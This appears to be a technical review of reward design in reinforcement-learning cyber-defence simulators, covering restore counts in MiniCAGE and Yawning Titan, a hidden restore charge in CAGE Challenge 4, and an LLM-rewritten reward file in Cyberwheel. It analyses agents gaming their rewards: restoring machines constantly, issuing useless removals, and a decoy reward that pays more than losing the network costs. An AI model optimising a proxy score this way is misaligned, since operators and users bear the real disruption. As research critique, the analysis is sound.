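Two defenders can earn similar scores with very different actions, so Bates and colleagues also counted their agents' actions. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the standard CAGE reward restored a machine in 85.6 of every 100 steps, even though each restore subtracted a point from their score. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward, which has no penalty for restoring, did so in 66.3 of every 100 steps. Few organizations would accept either rate, because restoring a machine wipes it.

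### The action counts

The table gives the average number of actions per 100-step episode in MiniCAGE. Analysis and a few other actions make up the remainder.

| Reward used in training | All restores | Workstations | Enterprise servers | Operational server | Removals | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE | 85.6 | 16.3 | 57.4 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| Sparse positive | 66.3 | 62.9 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 15.4 | 7.5 |
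| Sparse positive-negative | 75.2 | 62.9 | 5.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 7.2 |
| Sparse negative | 28.6 | 6.7 | 4.8 | 17.2 | 14.3 | 15.6 |

Most of these restores cannot have removed an attacker with root access. The attacker gained root access about 34 times per episode against the standard agents and 22 times against the sparse positive agents, so at most 40 percent of the standard agents' restores and a third of the sparse positive agents' restores can have undone a root compromise. The agents used the rest on machines where the attacker had only user-level access or none.

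Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can produce agents that make "sparing use of costly defensive actions" without any penalty for them. In the MiniCAGE results, this holds only relative to the standard agents. The sparse positive agents restored 22 percent less often, and mostly on less important machines, but they still restored a machine in two steps out of three.

The counts from Yawning Titan weaken the general claim. This table shows restores per 100 steps in the version with decoys, averaged over all network sizes. Nearly all the other actions were decoys.

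| Reward used in training | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 100 | 0.6 | 59.1 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 100 | 32.7 | 73.5 |
| Dense negative | 88.4 | 59.8 | 89.4 |
| Complex dense negative | 81.3 | 41.1 | 80.7 |
| Sparse negative | 67.6 | 43.0 | 82.4 |

Agents trained with the sparse positive reward restored a node at every step when the attacker moved first, more often than the agents that lost points for restoring. The sparse positive agents almost never restored anything when the defender moved first. Their reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the order of play.

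### When constant restoring is the best policy

An agent may restore machines constantly because no other policy scores higher in its gym, or because a better one exists but the agent didn't find it in training. Better training can help only in the second case.

When the attacker moves first in Yawning Titan, constant restoring is the best policy. The attacker always enters at the same node and can spread only from a node it already holds, so an agent that restores the entry node every time ends each step with a clean network and collects all 100 points. If the agent scans instead, there is a 90 percent chance that the step ends with a captured node, from which the attacker can spread in the next step.

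The agent also has to act before it can see whether an attack has happened. It chooses its action from the observation at the end of the previous step, when the network was clean, and the attacker moves before that action takes effect. In about ten steps of each episode, the attacker does nothing and the agent restores a clean machine. These restores are harmless in the simulator because a restored node is available again immediately, but on a real network, a machine restored at every step would be unusable.

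A modest penalty for restoring a machine would not change the best policy. The complex dense reward subtracts 0.5 points for a restore, but skipping one loses an expected 0.9 points in that step alone, and more if the attacker spreads. Agents trained on this reward restored less often because they had not found the best policy. In the 50-node network, they made 81 restores and left an average of ten nodes compromised.

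When the defender moves first, a decoy can stop the attack before any node is compromised. The sparse positive agents placed decoys in 99.4 of 100 steps, and in networks of up to 20 nodes they kept every node clean. This policy is just as repetitive as constant restoring, but it would probably disrupt users less. It depends on the defender always acting before the attacker, which no real defender can count on. Hicks and colleagues advise designers to avoid fixed turns where possible, and otherwise to test how sensitive a trained policy is to them.

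The sparse positive reward in MiniCAGE also gives agents little reason to limit restores. It penalizes neither removals nor restores, so an agent never scores better by choosing a removal over the more powerful restore, even though an operator would prefer a removal whenever it is enough. Constant restoring isn't necessarily the best policy there, since decoys might keep the attacker out equally well. But an agent that had learned to rely on restores would gain nothing by cutting unnecessary ones.

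### When a better policy exists

The standard CAGE reward penalizes restores, and the competition results show that constant restoring is far from the best policy under it. An agent that averages 85.6 restores loses at least 85.6 points, however well it defends the network. The two leading entries lost 11.5 and 13.8 points in 100 steps against the same B-line attacker, so they could have made at most about 14 restores.

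The standard agents lost roughly 99 points per episode, about 86 of them from their own restores. The remaining 13 points are somewhat fewer than the published access counts imply, possibly because some intrusions lasted only part of a step. Even a defender stuck in a cycle of restoring the same server should need fewer restores than these agents made. The attacker usually needs two steps to regain root access after a restore, so restoring the server every second step should normally be enough, for a loss of about 50 points.

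The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 experiments used MiniCAGE and the competition used the original simulator, whose faulty compromise penalty may have made the scores look better. MiniCAGE should have been easier in another respect, since Emerson and colleagues replaced the choice among decoys with one action per machine that places the strongest decoy available. The winning agent lost only 16.0 points when the Turing team retrained it with two faults fixed. No one has run the winning agent and the 2026 agents in the same version of the simulator, but the effect of the faults would have to be very large to account for the gap.

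The number of training steps probably doesn't explain it either. The 2026 agents trained for 2.5 million steps. Wolk and colleagues trained most of the individual policies in their competition ensembles for 1.6 or 3 million steps, and the best of these policies lost 72.7 points across all nine trials. Those trials include 360 steps against an active attacker, so this policy can have restored a machine in at most about one step in five.

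A poor training setup is a likelier cause. Wolk and colleagues' ensemble policies used larger neural networks and a curiosity bonus. Another of their agents used the same software library as the 2026 experiments, but with settings chosen by an automated search, and lost 17.0 points against B-line in 100 steps. Bates and colleagues kept the library's default settings. They also trained only against B-line, which should have made the task easier. These differences and the scores suggest that their standard agents converged to a poor policy that better training could have avoided.

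### Sacrificing the enterprise servers

Bates and colleagues suggest that the standard reward favors sacrificing the enterprise servers, a policy they consider unacceptable for a real network. To check this, the table shows how often the attacker gained root access to each kind of machine per episode, and how often it disrupted the operational server.

| Reward used in training | Workstations | Enterprise servers | Operational server | Disruptions |
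|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard CAGE | 4.20 | 21.80 | 8.12 | 0.03 |
| Sparse positive | 20.64 | 1.31 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 22.16 | 2.72 | 3.94 | 2.56 |

The standard agents behaved roughly as this explanation predicts. Against these agents, about 88 percent of the attacker's root access was on servers, yet it disrupted the operational server only once for every 270 times it gained root access there. Against the sparse positive agents, the attacker rarely reached that server, but it caused nearly one disruption for every time it gained root access there. The standard agents had evidently become very good at removing the attacker from the server at the last moment, while the sparse positive agents had little practice at this and seldom managed it.

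But the counts don't show that the reward makes this the best policy. The defender loses a point for each step an enterprise server is compromised, so an agent that lost 14 points in 100 steps cannot have left the attacker there for long. The sparse positive-negative agents in the same experiment are further evidence, because they mostly kept the attacker among the workstations yet scored almost the same as the standard agents under the standard reward.

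### Other repetitive policies

Two of the top agents in CAGE Challenge 2 also restored machines wastefully. In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tracked the state of every machine while the agents from CardiffUni, which finished first, and Mindrake, which finished third, played the challenge. Later in an episode, both agents often fell into a cycle in which the attacker broke into an enterprise server and the defender immediately restored it.

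About 65 to 70 percent of the two agents' restores were on machines where the attacker had only user-level access. Claypoole and colleagues say a removal would have worked just as well there and avoided the penalty. This claim probably overstates the waste, because a restore is more reliable when the attacker is about to gain root access. Still, many of these restores were probably unnecessary, and each would interrupt someone's work on a real network.

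CardiffUni's high-scoring agent used removal far more wastefully. About 56 percent of its actions were removals, but only around one removal in 200 targeted a machine where the attacker had the user-level access that a removal can clear. The agent used removal by default when it had no intrusion to respond to. The simulator falsely reported success, so the agent got little feedback showing that most removals did nothing.

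Mindrake's agent also used decoys by default. Against the attacker that does nothing, however, both agents did nothing at almost every step, so they earned their perfect scores in that test with almost no needless activity.

An agent can also learn to intervene constantly when its attacker is learning too. In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) modified Yawning Titan to train a ransomware attacker and a defender together on 50-node networks. Each action lost points, with restoring a node losing the most, and winning earned 5,000 points. One defender trained against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw, and another against an attacker that saw only the nodes it controlled and their neighbors.

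The defender that faced the better-informed attacker restored a node in 41.9 percent of its actions, compared with 33.4 percent for the other defender. It never chose to do nothing, although that action carried no penalty. Galinkin and colleagues describe its policy as a local optimum that limited the size of its losses instead of finding a way to win. Training for up to 10,000 epochs made its results worse, so longer training does not always fix the problem. The other defender also rarely did nothing (1.4 percent of its actions), so the attacker's extra knowledge explains the heavier use of restores better than it explains the constant intervention.

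The evidence that agents learn to idle or to isolate everything is weaker. Kunz and colleagues warn that a defender training alongside a weak attacker can receive a high reward for doing nothing. *Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) shares CSET's concern that a defender scored only on security could shut everything down. Its reward therefore penalizes each active defense at every step, but the loss of an asset only once. Both warnings are sound reasons to include operational costs in the reward, but neither describes a policy that a trained agent adopted.

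### Penalties and downtime

The simplest remedy is a higher penalty for each restore. The competition agents seem to have learned some precision from the existing penalty. Wolk and colleagues found that their six entries restored a clean machine only 0.2 to 0.6 times per 100-step game. But the agents made as many as 6.3 pointless removals and took up to 11 actions on machines the attacker couldn't reach, neither of which carried a penalty.

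But the standard agents in the 2026 experiments faced the same penalty and restored 86 times. Tripling the penalty would give them a stronger reason to find another policy, but would also discourage restores that a good defender needs. With ten steps left and no discounting, restoring a server that might otherwise stay compromised would be worthwhile only if the chance of compromise were above 30 percent, up from 10 percent. An agent that still hadn't learned to use decoys or removals might leave more servers compromised.

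When the attacker moves first in Yawning Titan, no restore penalty can produce a selective defender, because the attacks almost never stop and the agent has no better response than restoring. Suppose a designer subtracted f points from the sparse positive reward for each restore. An agent that restored at every step would earn 1 − f points a step, while one that gave up would soon earn almost nothing. Constant restoring would remain the best policy until f approached 1, and above 1 the agent would do better to stop defending the network.

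Raising all action costs by the same factor is unlikely to help. Galinkin and colleagues tried a wide range of factors, and the defender's policy stayed stable.

Simulating the downtime would account for the missing harm more directly. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a restore takes five steps. If each restore in the 2026 experiments had taken a machine offline for that long, the standard agents' 57 enterprise restores would have kept the three enterprise servers offline for up to 287 of their 300 server-steps. With the sparse positive agents, most of the disruption would have fallen on employees instead, because the four workstations those agents could restore would have been offline for up to 79 percent of the time. These figures show how much disruption a simulation leaves out when restores are instantaneous, although an agent trained with this downtime would behave differently.

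Claypoole and colleagues argue that the cost of a response should also depend on how many users it affects and what kind of work they do. There is some evidence that accounting for users changes agents' behavior. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that ordinary PPO agents in CAGE Challenge 4 learn to restore machines and block traffic less often because these actions disrupt simulated users, though a separate penalty for restoring also contributes.

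Downtime is harder to simulate well than a fixed penalty, because real responses can overlap and take effect after varying delays. Hicks and colleagues cite R3ACE, a continuous-time simulator, as a good example, but note that researchers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem.

### Cooldowns and restricted actions

A cooldown would prevent the defender from restoring the same machine again for a set number of steps. With a ten-step cooldown, an agent could restore the three enterprise servers at most 30 times in 100 steps, about half as often as the standard agents did. It would have to learn other ways to keep the attacker out.

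A cooldown can also block justified restores. An attacker that regained root access two steps after a restore could keep it for the next eight steps unless the defender had another way to evict it. An attacker that learned the rule could wait for a restore and then attack. A short cooldown based on how long a real rebuild takes would be easier to justify than one chosen only to improve the action counts.

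A designer can instead restrict which actions the agent may choose in each situation, a technique called action masking. For example, the agent might be allowed to restore a machine only if it shows signs of intrusion. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking actions that are impossible in the current situation, partly because trying them wastes training time. Masking actions that are possible but disruptive goes further, because it builds the designer's judgment into the agent.

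*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* tested action masks based on signs of compromise in CybORG. Its two masked defenders learned faster than ordinary PPO and allowed averages of 2 and 29 disruptions, compared with 99 for PPO. The better one also took precautions before an attack, so masking may not explain all of its advantage. A scripted restoring defender allowed 837 disruptions, only 13 percent fewer than one that just monitored the network, so frequent restoring does not guarantee good protection.

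A mask's reliability depends on the accuracy of the alerts it uses. If the detection system misses an intrusion, the mask may block the restore that would remove it, and false alarms would still allow unnecessary restores. Operators could reduce the risk of blocking a needed restore by letting a person override the mask.

### Reporting restores beside the score

Publishing the number of restores next to the score is the remedy that requires no change to the gym. It fits Hicks and colleagues' advice to examine how often an agent uses each action. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target.

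The total number of restores is not enough to judge an agent, however. In MiniCAGE, the sparse negative agents restored least often, at 28.6 times per episode, but allowed the most disruptions, at 4.93. A useful report would include the number of disruptions and break restores down by type of machine and by whether an intruder was present. It would also show the spread across training runs, since an average of 66 restores could come from similar agents or from a mixture of some that rarely restore and others that restore constantly. It would cover removals and decoys in the same detail, because an agent penalized only for restores may repeat another action instead.

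## CAGE Challenge 4: users' lost work, mission phases and a hidden charge

In CAGE Challenge 2, the defender lost one point for wiping a machine, whether it was an idle laptop or a busy server. CAGE Challenge 4, released in February 2024, bases most of the score on what simulated users get done, and Claypoole and colleagues say it addresses some of their concerns about the earlier challenge's realism. But the simulator also subtracts one point for every restore a defender requests, a penalty missing from the official reward tables. An audit in November 2026 found that this penalty accounts for a large part of the scores researchers had been comparing.

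### A base with users on every machine

The network belongs to a fictional military base that coordinates drone patrols. TTCP divides it into a headquarters, two deployed networks called A and B, and a contractor network that controls the drones. Each deployed network has a restricted zone and an operational zone. Every zone has 1 to 6 servers and 3 to 10 user machines, and the numbers change each episode. Five blue agents share the defense, one for each deployed zone and one for the three zones of the headquarters. No agent defends the contractor network, where the attacker starts and has a permanent foothold. *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, 2025) says the organizers wanted to test teams of agents because a single agent scales poorly to large networks.

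A green agent simulates a user on every machine. In any step it may do local work, try to reach a server, or do nothing. Working and connecting each have a 1 percent chance of setting off a false alarm, so 50 busy users would produce about one false alarm every two steps. Users occasionally let the attacker in by opening a phishing email or using a service the attacker has compromised.

The blue team loses points when a user's local work fails, when a user can't reach a service, and when the attacker carries out an *impact*, which stops a service. A user who accesses a compromised service triggers the same penalty as an impact. While a blue agent restores a machine, the machine is unavailable and its user's work fails. Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* that the team loses points for a failed user action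 whichever side caused it. Disruption by the defender and by the attacker therefore counts in the same unit, so in principle the designer doesn't need to guess how large a penalty to set for a restore.

### The same outage at ten times the price

Each episode lasts 500 steps and moves through three phases. In phase 1 every mission has low priority. In phase 2A the mission in deployed network A has high priority, and in phase 2B the mission in network B does. Each cell in the table lists TTCP's penalties, in points, for failed local work, a service a user can't reach, and an impact or access to a compromised service, in that order.

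| Zone | Phase 1 | Phase 2A | Phase 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
| Contractor network | 0 / 5 / 5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted Zone A | 1 / 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 / 3 |
| Operational Zone A | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 | 1 / 1 / 1 |
| Restricted Zone B | 1 / 3 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 / 3 |
| Operational Zone B | 1 / 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 / 1 | 10 / 0 / 10 |
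| Internet | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

If a blue agent restores a machine in Operational Zone A and the machine's user tries to do local work in three of the five steps the restore takes, the team loses 3 points for the failed work in phase 1, 30 in phase 2A and 3 in phase 2B. An agent that detects a possible infection shortly before phase 2A therefore has a good reason to restore the machine at once. The standard observation includes the current phase but not the time left in it, so the agent must count steps to plan this way.

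The phases have less effect on whether a restore is worthwhile at all. In Operational Zone A, the penalty for an impact also rises from 1 point to 10 in phase 2A, so the outage in the example is equivalent to three impacts in either phase. An agent that weighed the outage against the impacts would make the same choice in both phases, although a mistake in phase 2A would lose it ten times as many points.

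The penalties for the two missions are slightly asymmetric. While mission B is active, the team loses 3 points when a user in Restricted Zone A can't reach a service. While mission A is active, it loses only 1 point for the same failure in Restricted Zone B. TTCP describes the inactive mission as low priority in both cases, so the difference may be an oversight.

The team loses no points when an attacker takes over a workstation but does nothing a user would notice. In CAGE Challenge 2, it lost 0.1 points a step once the attacker had root access. After phase 1, contractor users' failed connections also carry no penalty. The defenders could then block traffic from the contractor network, where the attacker has a permanent base, and lose points only when users elsewhere tried to reach it. A real commander would probably object to this because that network controls the drones.

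The zero for unreachable services in the active operational zone is easier to justify. The base's policy is to cut that zone off from every other network while its mission is active, so a defender that closes the firewall is following that policy.

### A charge on every request

Every action in CAGE Challenge 2 took one step. In CAGE Challenge 4, blocking or allowing traffic still takes one step, but analyzing a machine or setting a decoy takes two, removing an intruder takes three, and restoring a machine takes five. The attacker needs four steps to exploit a service and two more to gain root access, so recapturing a machine takes one step longer than restoring it. An agent can't respond on other machines while it restores one, and the headquarters agent may have 48 machines to guard.

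TTCP instructs agents to wait until one action finishes before starting another. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) reports that if an agent doesn't wait, the simulator drops the new request without queuing it or returning an error, and records the agent as asleep for that step. The standard observation doesn't show whether the agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to track how long its own actions take.

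The simulator then charges the team one point for every restore that a defender requested in that step, including any it has just dropped. If five agents each request a restore at every step of an episode, they lose 2,500 points but complete at most 500 restores, because each restore takes five steps. If they waited for each restore to finish before requesting another, they would complete the same 500 and lose 500 points.

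A comment in the code describes the charge as a flat penalty for the machine's downtime. But the score already counts downtime through users' failed work, so the charge is the double counting that Knox and colleagues warned about. In the earlier example, it raises the loss from 3 points to 4 in phase 1 and from 30 to 31 in phase 2A. It also blurs the distinction that the user-based score was meant to make between busy and idle machines, because restoring a machine that nobody needs loses 1 point instead of none.

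Some researchers knew that restores carried a charge. Rice and colleagues point out that *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (Singh, 2024) mentions a penalty for costly actions such as restoring. In 2024 a user also reported on the project's public issue tracker that restoring was the only blue action with a cost. But nobody had reported that the charge applied to dropped requests. This was hard to notice because the simulator's function for breaking a reward down by machine fails with an error, and the standard interfaces return a single number that already includes the charge.

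### How much of a score is the charge?

To measure the charge, Rice and colleagues ran two learned defenders that later papers use for comparison because their code and trained policies are public. KEEP represents the network as a graph and finished fifth of 14 in the competition. H-MARL Expert, the defender from Singh's project, divides the work among several sub-policies, and its developers released it after the competition ended. The audit closely reproduced both published scores, with −191.3 for KEEP (published as −193.7) and −131.3 for H-MARL (published as −129.5). The table gives results from a separate comparison in which each defender played 100 episodes with the same environment seeds.

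| Average per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard attacker** | | |
| Score | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Restores requested | 77.46 | 37.20 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| **More damaging attacker** | | |
| Score | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |
| Restores completed | 74.0 | 40.9 |
| Charge as a share of the loss | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| **Standard attacker, no check for busy agents** | | |
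| Score | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Restores requested | 180.91 | 183.18 |

Against the standard attacker, H-MARL finished 50.89 points ahead, and 40.3 of those came from its smaller restore charge. Removing the charge from the finished runs would leave H-MARL ahead by less than 11 points, at about −99 to −110. This calculation only adjusts the scores, and agents trained without the charge would probably restore machines at different rates. Needing half as many restores may also count somewhat in H-MARL's favor. But anyone who relied on the official reward tables would have attributed the whole 50.89-point gap to users' lost work and the attacker's impacts.

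KEEP's 77 restores took up about 15 percent of its five agents' time, and H-MARL's restores took up about 7 percent. The MiniCAGE agents, by contrast, restored machines constantly.

The more damaging attacker, which Rice and colleagues call Wrecker, uses the same actions as the standard one in different proportions. When the standard attacker has root access to a machine and hasn't yet scanned the surrounding subnet, it scans half the time and otherwise chooses impacts or degrades the machine, which makes users' work fail more often. In the same situation, Wrecker chooses impacts or degradation 95 percent of the time. It also gains root access faster and tends to return to machines it already controls.

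Wrecker raised both defenders' losses about sixfold, yet they completed almost as many restores as before, so the charge became a small share of the total. A one-point charge can largely determine how two defenders compare against a mild attacker but hardly affect the comparison against a damaging one. The nearly unchanged number of restores also suggests that these policies, which weren't retrained for Wrecker, didn't adjust their use of restores to the harm at stake.

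### Points lost for restores that never happened

KEEP and H-MARL avoid charges for dropped requests because their software reads the busy signal from the simulator's raw output and makes them wait. When Rice and colleagues turned this check off without retraining the policies, KEEP lost 99.58 more points per episode and H-MARL lost 145.98 more. Each of these added losses is larger than the gap between first and fifth place on the competition leaderboard.

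H-MARL's additional loss consisted entirely of charges. In all 100 episodes, the simulator carried out the same actions with and without the check, so nothing changed for the users or the attacker. The defender lost a point for each of 146 restores that never happened. KEEP requested about 103 more restores per episode with its check off, and the charges for these explain its additional loss to within statistical error. With both checks off, the two defenders' scores were only 4.49 points apart.

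The researchers repeated the KEEP test against Wrecker and eight other attackers. The additional loss ranged from 82 to 155 points, and in most cases they couldn't detect anything contributing to it besides the charge.

The check also affects training. Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with and without it, in four pairs of runs. The agents trained without the check were ahead after 100 policy updates but behind after 200 in all four pairs. After 400 updates, they averaged −707.6, compared with −457.8 for the others, with the check switched on for both groups during evaluation. With the check off, the agents trained without it still sent about 152 restores per episode to busy agents. They had lost a point for each such request during training, but the switched-off check reported every agent as free, so they had little information for learning when to avoid these requests.

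Something other than the charge may have held the agents back. KEEP's normal training software skips the steps in which an agent is busy and credits any rewards from those steps to the agent's next decision. Switching off the check changes this handling of busy steps as well as the penalties, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The same rule applies to requests from outside the defender. In another experiment, a supervisor script that could see every compromised machine ordered restores on top of the defender's own actions. When it sent its orders immediately under Wrecker, the simulator carried out only 60.5 percent of them on KEEP and 35.8 percent on H-MARL. When the script waited for each agent to become free, scores rose by 172.7 points on KEEP and 316.3 on H-MARL. The charge accounted for only 12 and 21 points of these gains. Most of the rest probably came from restores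 that were no longer dropped, although some of the earlier loss came from the script pausing after every order, including dropped ones.

The dropped orders had also misled the researchers. With immediate orders, the script recovered 48.7 percent of the additional loss that Wrecker caused for KEEP but only 14.0 percent for H-MARL, so the researchers concluded that H-MARL was harder to supervise. When orders waited instead of being dropped, the script recovered 67.3 percent for KEEP and 58.7 percent for H-MARL, and the remaining difference may be due to chance.

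### More accurate, and 333 points behind

A restore does the most good on a machine that an intruder controls. 45.6 percent of KEEP's restores hit such a machine, and the rest wiped about 42 clean machines per episode. KEEP still did much better than chance, because the attacker was present on only 18.9 percent of the machines it defended at any given time.

Rice and colleagues compared KEEP with a version that added a rule based on perfect knowledge of where the attacker was. Whenever an agent was responsible for a compromised machine, the rule requested a restore of that machine. Otherwise, KEEP chose the action. The combined version's restores were correct 65.2 percent of the time, more often than those of KEEP alone, but it scored 333 points lower and won only 1 of 100 matched episodes.

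The rule repeated its restore request even while an earlier restore was still running. It made 402 requests per episode, of which the simulator carried out about 74. In total, the combination lost 364 more points in restore charges than KEEP did. Without any charges, it would have finished 31 points ahead.

When the researchers made the rule wait, the simulator carried out the same actions in every episode, and the score rose by 327 points. The combination was then 5.5 points behind KEEP, a difference too small to be meaningful. It still lost 37 more points in charges than KEEP because it completed more restores, which canceled its 31-point advantage on the rest of the score. Which defender is better depends on whether those additional restores did harm not already reflected in the users' failed work. If they didn't, the flat charge hid a real improvement.

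The one-point charge for a restore matters less when the attacker is more destructive. Against Wrecker, a similar rule that waited its turn added about 71 restores per episode and cut KEEP's loss from 1,116 points to 328, a gain of about 11 points per added restore. The rule had perfect information, which no real defender would have, but the result shows how much well-aimed restores can be worth.

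Singh proposes judging defenders by precision, false positives and the share of clean machines as well as by reward, but precision depends on how researchers define a correct restore. If a restore counts as correct whenever the defender has seen an unresolved alert about the machine, KEEP's precision rises from 45.6 to 71.6 percent for the same restores, even though many of those alerts are false or out of date. Another 2026 paper, on a defender called ACDZero, reports 61 percent precision for KEEP and 71 percent for its own agent without defining a correct restore, so the comparison is weak evidence of which agent wastes fewer restores.

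### A fixed loop beats a learned policy

The third- and fourth-placed entries in the competition didn't use a learned policy. PUNCH Cyber's *PUNCH CAGE 4 Agent Submissions* describes a loop that analyzes the machines in each subnet in turn and restores any that appear infected. The test for infection is a single threshold on a property of the files that the analysis finds. One version scored −142.72 and the other −167.25. The team's learned agent, trained with PPO, scored −1,113.1 and would have placed 11th.

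The team first had to fix a gap in the standard observation, which left out the results of analysis. An agent relying on that observation would spend two steps analyzing a machine and learn nothing about its files. PUNCH Cyber gave the learned agent the same file data, so missing information doesn't explain why that agent did so badly.

Charges for dropped restores may be part of the reason. The loop counts steps, so it could wait for each action to finish. The team built the PPO agent on one of the standard interfaces, which hide the busy signal. If the agent often requested restores while busy, it could have lost hundreds of points. PUNCH Cyber reports no restore counts, so this is only a possibility, and the agent may simply have trained poorly.

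The winning team also made better use of alerts, which the simulator reports only in the step when they occur. According to the organizers' paper, as Rice and colleagues quote it, the team's entry kept each alert in memory until it had restored the machine or removed the intruder.

The table compares the published scores with the restore counts in the audit. A dash means that the audit gives no count.

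| Defender | Score | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|
| First place | −113.81 | – |
| Second place | −118.46 | – |
| H-MARL Expert (after the competition) | −129.53 | 37 |
| Analyze-and-restore loop, version 1 (third place) | −142.72 | – |
| HC-MARL, three-level version (2026) | −146.2 | 227 to 233, in separate trials |
| Analyze-and-restore loop, version 2 (fourth place) | −167.25 | – |
| KEEP (fifth place) | −193.68 | 77 |
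| PPO agent with file data | −1,113.1 | – |
| Does nothing | −6,592.68 | 0 |

HC-MARL, a hierarchical defender published in 2026, reportedly lost 146.2 points in total, but its restores alone, about 230 at one point each, would lose more than that. That many restores would also take up about a third of its agents' time. Either its developers' scores exclude the charge, or the agent restored far fewer machines in the scored runs than in the trials that produced the counts. The first explanation is plausible because the simulator doesn't charge for restores by agents that it runs itself. Rice and colleagues hadn't asked HC-MARL's developers. HC-MARL also uses seven agents instead of the official five, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others.

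Small differences in the table may also be due to chance. The official evaluation fixes the random seed for the network but not for the policy, and two evaluations of the same KEEP policy on the same networks differed by as much as 14.9 points. The first two entries are only 4.65 points apart. Training adds more variation. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in the training software, then trained KEEP for 2,000 updates from each of three seeds. The resulting policies scored −317, −219 and −190.

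A defender can also do much worse than doing nothing. In sample output on the challenge website, TTCP (2024) shows a placeholder agent losing 18,386 points, almost three times as many as an idle team. The website doesn't describe how the agent behaves, and the example may come from an earlier version of the simulator. But restores can subtract at most 2,500 points per episode, so much of the loss probably came from disrupting users, for example by blocking their traffic. In CAGE Challenge 2, whose score didn't include such users, even random actions scored better than doing nothing.

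### Intended behavior and proposed fixes

Rice and colleagues report that the challenge lead explained in April 2024 that the simulator ignores additional actions while a blue agent is busy, and the maintainers closed the query as intended behavior. They were also reluctant to change the related rule that exempts the simulator's own agents from the restore charge. They wrote that a change would make agents impossible to compare after the challenge, and planned to update the documentation instead. This was reasonable in the middle of a competition, but researchers have continued to use the reward tables without the charge.

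Rice and colleagues call dropping requests a sound design, but they want the simulator to return an error when it drops one and to include the busy signal in the standard observation. They also propose charging only for restores that the simulator accepts, and listing the charge in the official reward tables. These changes would stop defenders from losing points for restores that never happen, but the score would still count the downtime of a completed restore twice.

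The audit's findings apply only to CAGE Challenge 4 and two learned defenders. CAGE Challenge 2 can't have the same fault because its actions take a single step. Rice and colleagues didn't test an agent designed around the standard observation, so the losses with the check switched off are those of policies that normally rely on the check. The supervisor in their experiments was a script, and a person might respond differently to an order that had no effect.

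For published scores, they recommend five disclosures:

- the exact trained policy and version of the code
- the random seeds, the number of episodes, the way the policy picks its actions, and what any reported spread measures
- the scenario and the rule used for scoring
- the attacker
- how the researchers counted actions, including the numbers of restores requested and completed

The first four cover information that any comparison of scores needs, but none of the five published sets of results that Rice and colleagues examined provides all of it. The last applies only to simulators like this one, where an agent can lose a point for a restore without wiping anything.

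## Who sets the weights: experts, a language model or the operator

In the gyms described so far, the people who built or adapted the simulator also chose the weights before training began. One line of research instead uses a language model to set the weights. A second trains defenders with different priorities so that the network's operator can choose among them later.

### Immediate and recurring rewards in Cyberwheel

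The language-model experiment uses Cyberwheel, a gym from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, by its developers Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024), lists an "arbitrary reward function" among the challenges of using reinforcement learning for network defense. Cyberwheel lets the user set the reward values. Each action has an immediate reward, which counts once, in the step when the agent acts, and a recurring reward, which counts in that step and every later one unless another action cancels it. The user can therefore penalize isolating a machine for as long as it stays cut off, which Yawning Titan's 10-point penalty does not do.

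In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues used a Cyberwheel network of 15 machines. Their defender could place a decoy machine, remove one or do nothing. Each move by the scripted attacker had a value, from 1 point for scanning the network to 50 for an impact such as encrypting a system. The defender lost those points when the target was real and gained points when it was a decoy.

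Rewarding hits on decoys also carries a risk. *Trident* (2026) trained an attacker in Cyberwheel without a penalty for hitting decoys. The attacker kept collecting points from the fake machines, so both sides' rewards rose together.

### The rewritten price list

Mukherjee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, a description of the gym and the reward file written by human experts. They asked it to answer as an expert in cyber operations and change the file to make the defender more proactive. Its first version rewarded the defender for placing decoys. They then asked for a version in which a decoy still carried some penalty. Each cell in the table gives the immediate reward, then the recurring one.

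| Action | Expert baseline | Proactive, version 1 | Proactive, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 / 0 | −5 / −1 | −5 / −1 |
| Place a decoy | −20 / 0 | +20 / +2 | −5 / −0.5 |
| Remove a decoy | −1 / 0 | −10 / −2 | −10 / 0 |

In the expert version, placing a decoy subtracts as much reward as one successful privilege escalation, which is 40 percent of what an impact subtracts. So an agent has to expect some benefit before it places a decoy.

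Version 1 removes that trade-off. Under the published formula, an agent that placed a decoy at every step of a 100-step episode would earn 2,000 points in immediate rewards and 10,100 in recurring ones. With the experts' values for the attacker, an impact at every step would subtract only 5,000, so the agent could lose the whole network and still finish with a score well above zero.

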